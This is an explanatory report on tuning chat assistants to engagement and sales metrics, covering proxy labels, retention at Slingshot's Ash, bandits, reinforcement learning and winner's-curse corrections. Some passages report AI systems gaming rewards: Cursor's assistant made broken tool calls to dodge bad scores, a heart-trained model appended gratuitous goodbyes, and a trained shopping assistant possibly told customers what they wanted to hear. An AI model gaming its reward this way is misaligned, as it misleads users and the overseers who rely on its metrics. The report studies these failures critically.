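- The label must match the outcome. Returning within six hours has to go together with the engagement that the live test measures.
- The classifier must respond to real differences in how candidates behave, including replies unlike any in the logs it learned from.
- The set of examples, and the method of combining their scores, must preserve the differences that appear among real users.

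They should be checked in this order, because improving a later one cannot fix a mistake in an earlier one. If six-hour returns are the wrong label, a better set of examples only helps the model predict the wrong outcome more precisely.

The audit covers 489 contrasts from 27 experiments, where a contrast is a comparison of one candidate with its control. Some of the early experiments had helped to build the predictor, so the best evidence comes from 113 contrasts in eight experiments that ran after Li and colleagues had fixed it. In 68 of these, engagement clearly rose or fell. The predictor called a rise or fall 75 times and was right 58 times. The usual summary of such a record is the F1 score, which is

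2 × correct calls / (all calls + all real changes).

This gives 116/143, or 81.1%. The classifier's score alone produced 72 calls, of which 24 were right and 31 were in the wrong direction, for an F1 of 34.3%.

Nearly all of that improvement came from 35 contrasts between models of different capability levels. The classifier predicted the wrong direction in 31 of them, and the full predictor corrected this because it included information on which model was more capable. In the 78 contrasts between models of the same level, the predictor scored 66.7% and the classifier alone 63.0%, a difference too small to establish that the predictor is better. These same-level figures are the relevant ones for a shop that rewrites its system prompt, because it keeps the same model. Li and colleagues chose this analysis after the results were in, although every prediction came before its experiment.

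The audit tests the whole chain against live engagement. It does not separately confirm that the label or the classifier is sound, or test whether engagement is worth having. Li and colleagues write, "The optimization target is not user welfare." A user may return within six hours because the first answer was useful, or because it was wrong and the problem remains. Li and colleagues recommend using the predictor to choose which candidates to test live, and relying on experiments and human review to decide what to launch.

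### Retention as a stand-in for recovery

Slingshot AI uses engagement to decide which version of its chatbot, Ash, to launch. Zhu and colleagues justify this by noting that people who use Ash more tend to improve more on the PHQ-9, a nine-question survey of depressive symptoms. They add that the company's main constraint at present is getting people to use Ash at all, and that it cannot measure long-term benefits until enough of them come back. They concede that the outcomes they ultimately care about, such as changes in symptoms, emerge too slowly to tune against.

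Zhu and colleagues' main evidence about Ash is an analysis of its users by Wolfe, Su and colleagues (2026), *Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental Health Chatbot Users*. They cite it for a dose-response association, a term from medicine for an effect that grows with the dose. Researchers assign the doses in a drug trial, but Ash's users choose how much to use it. Even in a large sample, the association could therefore reflect differences between the people who use Ash more and those who use it less.

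Suppose 1,000 people try such an app. It suits 500 of them, who all return the next day and eventually improve by 6 points on the symptom survey. It does nothing for the other 500, but 100 of them return anyway. Retention is 60%. People who return improve by 5 points on average and people who leave don't improve, which looks like a strong effect of use. The company then adopts a prompt that ends every first chat with an unfinished exercise, and 200 more of the people the app doesn't help return to complete it. Retention rises to 80%, but the average improvement across all 1,000 people is still 3 points. People who return still improve more than those who leave, so a new study of the association would not reveal the problem.

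In this example, improvement leads to use as much as use leads to improvement, because people keep using an app that helps them. Motivation could produce the same pattern, since someone determined to get better may talk to Ash every day while also sleeping more and seeing friends, and would improve even without the app.

Other studies of Ash do not rule out these explanations. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 American adults with at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety. Symptoms fell considerably within ten weeks, and people who used Ash more did better. But 57.2% of participants belonged to a group that did not respond, and the study had no comparison group. People often seek help when they feel worst, and some would have recovered anyway.

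Van Swearingen and Hull (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, looked for links between use and day-to-day functioning after four weeks, adjusting for people's functioning at the start. The adjustment addresses the possibility that heavy users were healthier to begin with, but not differences in motivation. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) compares active users with people who registered but never became active. The active users reported better health and functioning at work, but the paper's authors warn that the associations "cannot be interpreted causally" because people had sorted themselves into the groups. Hull, an author of three of these four studies, works at Slingshot.

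Retention is still useful to measure, because Ash can't help somebody who has left, and a prompt that removes an irritating habit probably improves both retention and symptoms. The checks for safety and sycophancy also rule out some of the worst ways to bring people back. But even if people who use Ash more improve more, a prompt that makes people use Ash more may not improve their symptoms more. The company could not check this in its eight test cycles because each lasted about 48 hours.

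A direct check would be to randomly assign users to one of two prompts for several weeks and then survey a random sample from each arm, including people who had stopped using the app. If changes in PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 5.5 points, about 500 answers per arm would be enough to detect a difference of one point. Slingshot would need only a few such trials, rather than one for every prompt, to learn whether the prompts that raise retention also tend to reduce symptoms.

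### Early measures and late outcomes

One-day retention and one-month sales are both early measures of outcomes that take longer to appear. Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they judge a drug by a blood test instead of waiting to see who survives. Chen and colleagues note that some treatments have improved such markers while patients got worse. An early measure can safely replace a late outcome if the change under test affects the late outcome only through the early measure. In that case, if a forecast of the late outcome already uses a user's early result, adding which version the user had should not improve it.

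Purchases fail this condition in the earlier lamp example. Under policy A, 92% of buyers were glad they had bought the lamp. If the shop had applied that rate to the 60 purchases under policy B, it would have predicted 55 satisfied buyers. Only 46 were satisfied, because policy B pressed people to buy, which made a purchase weaker evidence of satisfaction.

The condition is hard to verify for a new change, so a company has to look at its past tests and compare each one's effect on the early measure with its effect on the late one. This comparison is stronger evidence than a correlation among individual users because it shows what happens when the company changes something. However, the past tests must resemble the new one. Tests of page layout, for example, provide little evidence about the effects of an assistant that has begun to argue with customers.

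Li and colleagues made a limited comparison of this kind, between results after three days and after seven. In 87.8% of 286 contrasts, the result was the same at both points (a rise, a fall or no clear change), and no clear rise became a clear fall or the reverse. At Meta, three days may therefore be enough to predict the direction of a seven-day result, though a week is still short compared with the time it takes to form a habit or regret a subscription. An early result can also have the right direction but exaggerate the size of a benefit. In the support trial, the advantage in repeat contacts nearly halved between the second day and the fifth.

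Showing more advertisements on Google's search pages raises revenue at once, but users who see too many poor ones may learn over time to ignore them all. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) measured this learning in *Focusing on the Long-term*. They showed two randomly assigned groups different advertisements for a long period, then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what users had learned earlier.

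Researchers at Google found that poor advertisements, judged by their relevance and the quality of the pages they led to, made users less likely to click on advertisements in future, while good ones made them more likely to. They used these experiments to build a model that predicts the long-term effect of a change from short-term measurements. Google used the findings to halve the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages, a change that would have looked like a mistake in a test that measured only immediate revenue.

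The method suits a chat assistant that people use often. A company could give two groups different versions for three months, move both to the same version, and then check whether one group trusts the assistant's recommendations less. But the later outcome that Google measured was still commercial, and it matched users' interests only because people search every day and soon notice bad advertisements. People rarely buy sofas, so the furniture shop would have to ask its customers, some months after delivery, whether they would buy the same one again.

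## Ways to change the assistant in response to outcomes

Once a company has picked a metric, it can use the results to choose among replies that people wrote in advance, rewrite the system prompt, select the best-scoring reply from several the model drafts, or update the model's weights. Each method in this list changes the assistant more deeply than the one before. Deeper changes give the assistant more ways to raise the metric, including some that nobody at the company would have thought of or approved.

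### Choosing among fixed replies

In 2021, when someone clicked "Get help" on the printer page of the Windows settings, Microsoft's support bot offered up to six help topics from about 3,000. *Contextual Bandit Applications in a Customer Support Bot* (Sajeev, Huang and colleagues, 2021) explains how a contextual bandit chose the topics. A bandit is software that tries different options, receives a result only for the one it chose, and gradually shifts towards the options that do best. A contextual bandit also takes the situation into account, in this case the settings page the user came from.

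The bot learned from clicks and from answers to the question "Did this solve your problem?" Every four hours, software recounted each topic's recent successes and failures. For each visitor, it drew a random success rate for each topic from the range that the topic's record made plausible, and ranked the topics by these draws. This gave new topics a chance to be shown, which they would never get if the software always showed the topics with the best record. For example, if one topic had solved 80 problems out of 100 and a newer one had solved 3 out of 4, the newer topic would rank higher a little over a quarter of the time, because its plausible range is much wider. If it kept solving problems, it would move up. Otherwise, it would soon be shown rarely.

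For questions that users typed in, a more elaborate bandit raised the share of survey answers reporting a solved problem by 12% over the model it replaced. On the settings pages, the first self-updating version did well on engagement in its A/B test, so Microsoft rolled it out. A small group of users kept the editors' original lists, and comparing the two groups over time showed that the new version solved a smaller share of problems. Sajeev and colleagues then gave clicks less weight wherever they had enough survey answers. Over several weeks, the next version solved 2.4% more problems than the editors' lists did.

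A bandit can only choose among the options it is given, which limits the harm it can do. If the furniture shop used one to choose among four greetings, its staff could read all four beforehand. But if one greeting were "Only two left!" and it sold more sofas, the bandit would show it more often, whether or not it was true.

### Rewriting the system prompt

The furniture shop and Zhu et al. both improve their assistants by rewriting the system prompt. They compare versions in A/B tests and keep the one that performs better. Staff can still read the prompt, but they cannot foresee everything the model will do with it.

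A revised prompt can score better on average but fail on questions the previous prompt got right. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) tracks individual questions from five standard test sets through successive prompt revisions. If one prompt gets 70 out of 100 questions right and the next gets 73, the revision may have fixed three answers and broken none, or fixed thirteen and broken ten. The study also finds that improvements on the questions used to choose a prompt can differ from improvements on new questions.

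In a live A/B test, each customer gets only one version, so the test does not show which customers a new prompt has failed. The furniture shop could run both prompts on the same few hundred past questions and read the answers that differ. Whoever reads them will notice if the new prompt sells more sofas but has stopped mentioning door widths.

### Scoring several drafts

A reward model based on users' past behaviour can score replies before the assistant sends them. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, built several for Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors or fictional characters. They had 50 million excerpts from conversations, each ending in a chatbot reply. Depending on the reward model, a reply counted as good if the user kept talking, did not ask for a different reply, or both. For each message,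 the chatbot then drafted four replies and sent the one with the highest score, without any change to its own weights.

In a 30-day test, new users got either the plain chatbot or one with a reward model. The table shows the changes relative to the plain chatbot.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
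| User does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the gap between the last two rows may be due to chance, but the gap between the first two is clearer. The reward model that produced the longest conversations retained the fewest users of the three, which is broadly consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive use. All the changes are relative, so if 10% of users would have stayed anyway, a 30% increase means 13% stayed. The test did not measure whether the people who stayed were better off.

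The labels are crude. In the version that worked best for conversation length, the last two replies of every conversation counted as bad because the user left soon after them, even if the user left only to go to sleep.

Choosing among drafts limits how much the chatbot's behaviour can change. If the chatbot would write a certain kind of reply once in 100 messages, that kind will appear among the four drafts about 4% of the time. A reward model that always scores it highest can therefore make it only about four times as common.

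Updating the weights removes this limit. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's assistant would put a heart on a reply, which users did for about one message in 1,000. The researchers then repeatedly picked the best of four drafts and adjusted the assistant's weights towards it, so each new set of drafts came from the updated model. In a live test, the version trained most strongly to earn hearts received 28% more of them. But users often leave a heart when they finish a conversation, and models trained too strongly to earn hearts kept adding goodbyes such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

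### Training on purchases at JD.com

LOFA, the method that Zhang and colleagues developed with JD.com, updates the weights by reinforcement learning. The model tries out replies, a formula scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The first stage learns from purchases:

1. The researchers take logs from JD.com's shopping assistant and keep only the sessions that ended in a purchase. They had 7,001 of these, with about two exchanges each, and set aside a tenth for testing.
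2. The model receives the conversation, the customer's profile and the products that the search tool found. It writes five replies, each with a ranked list of recommendations.
3. Each reply earns a score for how high it ranks the item that the customer bought.
4. Training makes replies that scored above the average of the five more likely, and the others less likely.

The score is called NDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten places. When there is only one right answer, it equals

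1 / log₂(1 + position).

If the customer bought a green sofa, a list scores 1 for putting that sofa first, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third, 0.29 for tenth and 0 for leaving it out of the top ten. Suppose one of the five replies puts the sofa first, two put it third and two leave it out of the top ten. The average score is 0.4, so training strongly favours the first reply, slightly favours the next two and discourages the last two.

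This stage rewards the model for identifying a choice that a customer has already made. Pressuring the customer earns no reward, because the sale is over. However, the stage cannot teach the model when a sale should not happen, even with more purchase data. The data exclude a customer who left because every sofa was too wide, and they count a regretted purchase as a success because the score ignores returns. A separate rule gives −1 to any reply with too few recommendations, which would presumably include an honest "none of these will fit".

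The second stage trains the assistant on customers' follow-up messages, including those from sessions without a purchase. A language model checks each follow-up message for a complaint or correction. In about two thirds of the 8,249 examples, the customer added a requirement that the assistant could have inferred. For example, a customer who has already mentioned a narrow hallway might have to add that the sofa must fit through it. Training then compares two copies of the model, one given only the information the assistant had when it replied and one also given the correction. The first copy writes a new reply, and training shifts its probabilities for each word towards those of the second copy. This can correct mistakes that customers notice during the chat, but not those they discover after delivery.

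All the reported gains were measured offline. On the held-out purchase sessions, the trained model put the purchased item first 42% of the time, up from 27%, and average NDCG@10 rose from 0.44 to 0.65. On 812 held-out corrections, another language model rated 60% of the new replies as dealing with the customer's problem, up from about 55%.

One of Zhang and colleagues' examples of an improved reply raises doubts about that judge. A customer wanted only clothes that could arrive the same day, but the original assistant listed sets that would arrive the next day. The trained model recommended sets from two of the same brands and added that they qualified for express delivery, and the judge marked the problem as solved. The example doesn't show whether the sets did qualify. If they didn't, training had only made the model better at telling customers what they wanted to hear.

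### Updating the weights from live users

Other companies do run such training live. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a Taobao system that suggests searches to shoppers and updates its weights daily based on their clicks. In a 30-day live test, the whole system raised the orders credited to it by 10%. In a separate ten-day test, the daily updates increased clicks.

Cursor, a maker of programming tools, updates its coding assistant from users' reactions as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that training at first discarded every example in which the assistant made a broken tool call. The assistant learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this let it avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed the problem by counting those calls as failures. LOFA's first stage also discards failures. Its model cannot exploit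 this while it trains on finished sessions, but a version trained on live sessions might.

Sales can also rise when purchases are not part of the reward. In *One Model, Multiple Goals*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained ByteDance's assistants to get facts about a customer's account right and to write natural, relevant replies. In a 14-day live test, conversion in proactive sales rose by 16.5%. The company used purchases to check the result, so training did not directly reward the assistants for discovering which kinds of pressure work. However, some training questions were about credit limits and loan interest, and more borrowing is not always good for borrowers.

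### Advertising text trained on clicks

Meta has evidence from live use for training on a commercial outcome, though for advertisements rather than conversations. Its tool suggests variations on an advertiser's own text. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) paired past advertisements that had the same picture and audience but different wording. They marked the text with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that led to a click) as the better one in each pair. They would have preferred to use purchases, but these were too rare to give a clear signal.

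A reward model learned to predict the winner of each pair, and reinforcement learning then adjusted the writing model towards texts with high scores. The researchers subtracted points for differing too much from the original model, and also for length, because the model otherwise tended to write too much.

In a ten-week test in 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers either this model or one trained only to imitate good examples. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with the new model, at about 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The data are compatible with a true improvement between 0.7% and 13%. Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more ad variations. Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so part of the gain may come from having more texts to choose from.

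Jiang and colleagues suggest using the same approach for customer-support agents. With the advertising tool, an advertiser had to select each text before anyone saw it, a safeguard that a chat assistant lacks. The test did not measure whether the people who clicked bought anything or were glad they had.

### Learning when to end a sales call

Training on outcomes can also teach a seller to give up sooner. In *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025) studied 11,627 calls in which a European telecoms company asked its mobile customers to switch electricity provider. Only 5.5% of the calls ended in a sale, and the unsuccessful calls took up 82% of the salespeople's time.

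The researchers worked out in hindsight when each call should have ended. They gave a sale one point and subtracted, for each second of the call, what the company could expect to earn by using that second on another call. Under this scoring, it was best to finish calls that led to a sale and end the others at the first opportunity. They then trained a language model to decide from the transcript so far whether to end a call. The model only signals to the salesperson whether to continue and does not interact with the customer.

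They tested the model on 2,438 other past calls. With decisions after 60 and 90 seconds, it would have cut total call time by 36% and lost 4 of 132 sales. Adding a decision at 30 seconds would have raised the time saved to 54%, but the detailed results show that this version kept only 110 of the 132 sales, although the study's summary describes it as keeping nearly all of them. In a campaign six months later, the more cautious version would have lost 77 of 405 sales.

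Uninterested customers might welcome a shorter call. Salespeople tended to wait until they heard "I'm not interested", while the model detected earlier signs, such as customers still asking who was calling. But the predicted 33% increase in sales from the cautious version depends on using the 46 hours it saved to make about 850 more calls. More customers would therefore face some persuasion, although each unwilling customer would face less.

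The method would need a change to work for a chat assistant. It rewards ending a call because a salesperson's time is scarce. An assistant can hold thousands of conversations at once for very little money, and if there were no penalty for waiting, it would learn from the same training never to give up. The company would have to add a penalty for bothering the customer.

### Why one purchase says little about one sentence

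Credit assignment means working out which part of a conversation produced the result. Zhang (2026) reviews 69 papers on it in *From Reasoning to Agentic*. Common training methods, including the one in LOFA's first stage, give every word of a reply the same credit. If a shop applied such a method to whole conversations and rewarded purchases, a correct answer about the door width and a false claim that only two sofas were left would get equal credit for a sale.

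In principle, errors of this kind average out, given enough data. A sentence that makes no difference will appear at the same rate in failed conversations as in successful ones, so its credit and blame cancel. But to show that one sentence raises the share of chat users who buy by a tenth, from 8% to 8.8%, the furniture shop would need about 18,400 chats with the sentence and as many without it, which is more than four months of chats. Separating the effects is harder still because a single conversation contains dozens of sentences, and because a later purchase leaves more time for other influences.

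Even unlimited logs may not be enough to determine an action's effect. Suppose the assistant can see a customer's basket, but the logs don't record it. The assistant suggests a lamp only to customers with full baskets, and they buy as often as customers with empty ones. The suggestion may have put off people who were about to pay. Or people with full baskets may be mostly browsing, and the suggestion may have encouraged them to buy. Both explanations fit the logs. Zhang proves that in such cases no calculation based on the chat text, the action and the outcome can show even whether the action helped or hurt.

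The surest remedy is to return to the same point in a conversation, try two different replies and compare what follows. This is possible with a customer simulated by a computer program, but not with a real customer who has already read one of the replies. Jackson and colleagues warn, however, that simulating users introduces its own errors.

Several of the methods above avoid part of the problem by working with smaller units. Microsoft's bandit credits a click to the topic that the user chose. Thousands of people see the same Facebook advertisement, so its click-through rate measures the response to one short text. The corrections in LOFA's second stage refer to a particular reply. A shop can measure how one sentence affects sales by including it in a randomly chosen half of its chats, but it can test only a few sentences a year this way.

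## Running successive A/B tests and estimating the gain

A company can test whole prompts one after another and add up the gains, even if it cannot tell which sentence made the difference. The best-documented example is SAGE, the system Slingshot AI uses to rewrite the prompt of its mental-health chatbot, Ash.

### Eight cycles on Ash

HLTH (2025), a trade publication, describes Ash's model as one that Slingshot developed for psychology over 18 months. SAGE leaves that model alone and changes only the system prompt, which sets Ash's conversational strategies and safety procedures. In each cycle, software agents work through the latest conversations in four steps:

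1. An analyser runs scripts over the conversations and lists suspected causes of poor results.
2. An orchestrator picks the most promising suspicions.
3. Several investigators each check one suspicion by counting how often the problem occurs and reading examples.
4. Generators each write a complete new prompt that addresses one of the problems.

A run took about an hour and cost $66 on average, according to Zhu and colleagues. Clinicians then decided which drafts could go to users, but did not edit any. Each test included one to three candidates. For about 48 hours, the company randomly assigned users to the incumbent or a candidate, and each user kept the same version throughout. Automated checks for safety and sycophancy could disqualify a candidate, and did so in the fourth cycle. The company promoted the remaining candidate with the largest positive gain in next-day retention. It required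 neither a minimum gain nor statistical significance.

Some of the resulting instructions look sensible. By the end of the eighth cycle, the prompt included an instruction for Ash to let users decide how deep a conversation goes. If someone complains that their dog keeps peeing on the floor, Ash should talk about the dog and not suggest that they are really frustrated by a lack of control over their life.

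The table shows what the company promoted in each cycle, with gains relative to the incumbent's retention.

| Cycle | Promoted change | Measured gain | Standard error | Chance of beating the incumbent | Shrinkage factor | Adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First SAGE prompt | +5.91% | 5.00 | 88% | 0.12 | +1.63% |
| 2 | Slower deepening of first sessions | +2.45% | 2.74 | 82% | 0.32 | +1.48% |
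| 3 | None (incumbent kept) | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| 4 | Pacing of depth, ban on jargon | +1.52% | 4.46 | 63% | 0.15 | +1.10% |
| 5 | Honesty over agreeableness | +5.12% | 2.43 | 98% | 0.37 | +2.56% |
| 6 | Distinctive writing voice | +1.77% | 2.42 | 77% | 0.38 | +1.30% |
| 7 | More variety from turn to turn | +3.09% | 2.16 | 92% | 0.43 | +1.91% |
| 8 | "Active identity construction" | +6.53% | 3.07 | 98% | 0.27 | +2.53% |

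The standard error is the typical size of the error that chance adds to a measured gain. The true effect usually lies within two standard errors of the measurement, so the first prompt may have changed retention by anything from −4% to +16%. Only the promotions in cycles 5 and 8 passed the usual 95% threshold on their own. The tests were small for the effects being measured. If 30% of users return the next day, a standard error of 5% corresponds to about 1,900 users per arm, but reliably detecting a 5% change takes about 15,000.

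Zhu and colleagues argue that the eight results are convincing together, even though most are not on their own. Multiplying the measured gains (1.0591 × 1.0245 and so on) gives a total rise of 29.4%. They do not accept that figure, because the way the company chose the winners inflates it.

### The winner's curse

As with the furniture shop's ten prompts, the arm that wins a test usually leads partly by luck, so its measured gain is too high on average. This bias, called the winner's curse, can be large even when nothing has improved. Suppose each of Ash's eight cycles had tested two candidates exactly as good as the incumbent, with a standard error of 3.05%, the average for Ash's candidates. The company would have recorded an average gain of about 1.8% per cycle, and chaining the eight gains would have given a total of about 16%.

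The winner's curse affects the estimated gain more than the choice of arm. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) explain in *Valuing Winners* that a company choosing an arm only needs to know which is best, and their simulations support taking the one with the highest measured average. The company does have to correct for that selection when it predicts what the arm will deliver. They add that some corrections make the estimate so much less precise that a company can no longer tell whether the new version beats the old one.

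Zhu and colleagues correct each gain by shrinkage, which pulls a noisy measurement towards the result one would expect from a typical candidate. The adjusted gain is

*μ* + *b* × (measured gain − *μ*), where *b* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²).

Here *s* is the standard error. The prior mean *μ* is the average true effect of a candidate, and the prior spread *τ* is how much the true effects vary from one candidate to another. The researchers estimated both from all 19 candidates in the eight cycles, including the losers, and got 1.02% and 1.88%. The shrinkage factor *b* is close to 1 for a precise test and close to 0 for a very noisy one. For cycle 1,

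*b* = 1.88² / (1.88² + 5.00²) = 3.53 / 28.53 = 0.124,

and the adjusted gain is

1.02 + 0.124 × (5.91 − 1.02) = 1.63%.

Cycle 1 had the second-largest measured gain of the eight cycles, but its test was the noisiest, so adjusting for noise leaves only about an eighth of its lead over a typical candidate. Cycle 7 had the most precise test, and the same adjustment leaves 43% of its lead.

Compounding the seven adjusted gains gives a total rise of 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. If 30 users in 100 came back at the start, about 34 would come back at the end. The 95% interval for each individual gain includes zero, so the case for a real improvement depends on combining them.

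Zhu and colleagues also simulated the selection 200,000 times to see how much the winners' gains were exaggerated. Subtracting that exaggeration leaves a total gain of 11.1%. The simulation draws its true effects using the same prior mean and spread as the shrinkage formula, so it would not reveal a mistake in either value.

Large companies have found corrections of similar size. In *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, Kessler applied the same formula to the features that Amazon launched after A/B tests in 2023, and it reduced their estimated total effect by nearly 60%. The correction also changed which teams appeared to have contributed most, halving one product group's share of the total and raising another's by about 40%. These changes matter when a company allocates staff and money according to measured gains.

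The formula's result depends on its prior. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues at Meta, 2026) sets the prior mean to zero, which assumes that changes have no effect on average before they are tested, and shrinks very large results less than the simple formula does. Giving Ash's candidates a prior mean of zero and leaving the spread at 1.88% would reduce the chained gain to 7.7%, with an interval from −0.7% to 16.8%. The claim that the improvement is statistically clear therefore depends on assuming that SAGE's average candidate raises retention by about 1%.

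That assumption is reasonable, because agents that diagnose real conversations should do better than random edits. But the average of 1.02% has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, so the true value could be zero. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their interval is somewhat too narrow because it treats the prior as known. The formula also treats the candidates' errors as independent, even though the candidates in a cycle share one control group and all look better when users in that group happen to return less often than usual.

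Next-day retention across all the app's users rose by 13.7% over the same period, close to the adjusted estimate. However, the rest of the app was also changing, and there was no comparison group. Zhu and colleagues do not count this rise as confirmation. The new prompts probably did increase Ash's retention, but the tests measured the size of the increase poorly.

### Promoting prompts that make no difference

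The promotion rule often replaces the incumbent even when no candidate is better. Suppose a test has *Q* candidates, all exactly as good as the incumbent, and all the arms are the same size. Each of the *Q* + 1 arms is then equally likely to have the best result. The incumbent comes first with probability 1/(*Q* + 1), so the company replaces it with probability

*Q* / (*Q* + 1).

That is one time in two with one candidate, two in three with two candidates, and three in four with three.

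Seven promotions in eight cycles are therefore weak evidence that the prompts improved. If every cycle tested two useless candidates, the company would still have about a 20% chance of promoting a new prompt in at least seven of the eight cycles. With three useless candidates per cycle, the chance would be about 37%.

Launching a version with no real advantage can be harmless. *Test & Roll* (2018) considers a company that tests two versions on some of its customers and then gives one version to everybody else. If the versions have identical effects, the company earns the same profit whichever it picks. If one version is worse, extending the test to reach statistical significance keeps more customers on it. A significance test also provides no guidance on which version to launch when the result is unclear, and picking the one that did slightly better is then sensible.

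This argument assumes that the primary metric captures everything that matters about the change, or that the versions don't differ in any other way. It works well for two shades of a button. But two system prompts can bring back the same number of users while giving different advice, and choosing between them on retention alone then comes down to chance. If new prompts are as likely to help as to harm in other respects, the side effects will tend to cancel out over many cycles. They will accumulate if the current prompt has a useful feature that a rewrite can easily lose, or if all the drafts come from a process aimed at increasing retention.

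Suppose the furniture shop's assistant warns customers when a sofa may not fit through their door. The warning has no net effect on sales, so the shop's A/B tests would not reveal its loss. Every month the shop tests two new prompts that sell as well as the current one, and each has a one-in-ten chance of omitting the warning. Under the same promotion rule as Ash, the shop replaces its prompt in two months out of three on average. After a year, there is about a 56% chance that the warning has disappeared, assuming that nobody notices and puts it back.

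The shop could instead require a 95% chance that the new prompt is better. Useless candidates would then replace the incumbent in at most one month in ten, and the probability of losing the warning within a year would fall to 11% or less. But the shop would also reject many real improvements. With a standard error of 3%, a prompt that truly raised sales by 2% would pass only about one test in six. A company that cannot run larger tests has to decide which mistake is worse, and the answer depends on how much it knows about the side effects.

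### Stopping when the numbers look good

Ash's tests run for a fixed time. Many companies instead watch results as they arrive and stop as soon as the new version is clearly ahead, a practice known as peeking. An ordinary significance test with a 5% threshold gives a false alarm in one out of 20 tests of identical versions if the company checks the result only once, at a time chosen in advance. Each further look is another chance for a random difference to cross the threshold. According to Spotify's *What is a Peeking Problem?*, five looks raise the false-alarm rate to about 14%.

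*Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) shows a commercial testing service's dashboard on which the "chance to beat baseline" climbs above 95% during a test, even though both arms were the same web page. In the paper's simulations, checking continuously for up to 10,000 observations more than doubles the false-alarm rate. Someone who could run a test forever and waited for a significant result would always get one eventually.

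A sequential test gives a result that remains valid no matter when the company stops. After each new visitor, the software calculates how many times more likely the data are if the arms differ than if they are identical, averaged over the range of plausible differences. It declares a difference once this ratio reaches 20. If the arms are identical, the ratio's expected value remains 1 however long the test runs, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the manager checks the dashboard every hour.

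*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulates surveys in which people choose between two invented profiles and none of the features being tested has any effect. The researchers checked the results after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. The ordinary test produced far too many false positives, while an always-valid test kept the false positive rate below 5%. In *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) report building always-valid tests into Adobe's commercial testing service and trying them on thousands of real experiments.

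A test that can be stopped at any time can need more users than an ordinary test, whose sample size is fixed in advance. Johari and colleagues, who all had ties to the testing company Optimizely, compared the two on more than 40,000 past experiments. Their sequential test sometimes took two or three times as many users as an ordinary test planned with exact knowledge of the effect. But nobody knows the effect beforehand, and when the planner's guess was wrong by 30% or 50%, the sequential test usually finished much sooner.

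The "chance of beating the incumbent" in Ash's results is a Bayesian probability, which combines the data with a prior. Statisticians disagree about whether Bayesian tests are safe to monitor continuously. Deng, Lu and Chen (2016), in *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain*, prove that they are safe under proper stopping rules. But a Bayesian probability is only as reliable as its prior, and Ash's prior treats a 50% gain as being as plausible as a 1% gain. With this flat prior, the chance of beating the incumbent is an ordinary significance result in another form, so stopping a test the first time it reaches 95% would produce the same excess of false alarms as repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test.

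A sequential test would not solve Ash's main problems. The promotion rule has no significance threshold, so the more careful threshold of a sequential test would change nothing unless the company began to use it. A sequential test also would not remove the winner's curse. A test that stops when a result looks impressive tends to stop when chance has inflated the measured gain, so the gain still needs correcting.

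### Effects that change after the test

Even an accurately measured 48-hour gain may not last, because users sometimes respond to a change only while it is new. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) describes software that looks for these novelty effects in a test's daily results. It found many, mostly in experiments whose owners had not suspected one. Big changes that people want to explore were among the most likely to produce them. The software can misclassify ordinary differences between weekday and weekend behaviour as novelty effects. A 48-hour test covers too few days to distinguish a trend from a novelty effect or a weekend difference.

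Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected the experience of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most agreed that novelty effects are common but disagreed about how often these effects would change a decision. At Pinterest, notification badges first raised the number of daily users by 7%, but the gain later fell to 2.5%. Effects can also grow. A change in how a social media platform ranks content may take about a month to have half of its eventual effect on daily use.

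The specialists thought that gains rarely turn into losses. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. The exceptions fall mainly into three groups: changes to the quality of content, aggressive efforts to make money from game players, and some pricing experiments. An assistant that starts to press customers to buy resembles the first two more than a typical Netflix test. Sigerson and colleagues add that systematic public evidence is scarce because long experiments are expensive and companies usually end the obviously bad ones early.

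Changes over time matter more when a company combines the results of successive tests by multiplying their gains. Suppose each of eight new prompts brings regular users back 2% more often because it makes Ash feel fresh, and the effect wears off before the next prompt is introduced. Every test is accurate, and the combined gain is 17%. But a direct comparison between the original prompt and the latest would find a gain of at most 2%.

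The same person may also take part in several cycles. Slingshot reassigns users at random each time, so each comparison is fair for the people in it, but someone who learned to like or distrust Ash under an earlier prompt brings that experience to the next test. The 95% interval calculation assumes that the cycles are independent, which Zhu and colleagues note is only approximately true. If people's past experience pushes several results in the same direction, the real uncertainty is greater than the interval indicates.

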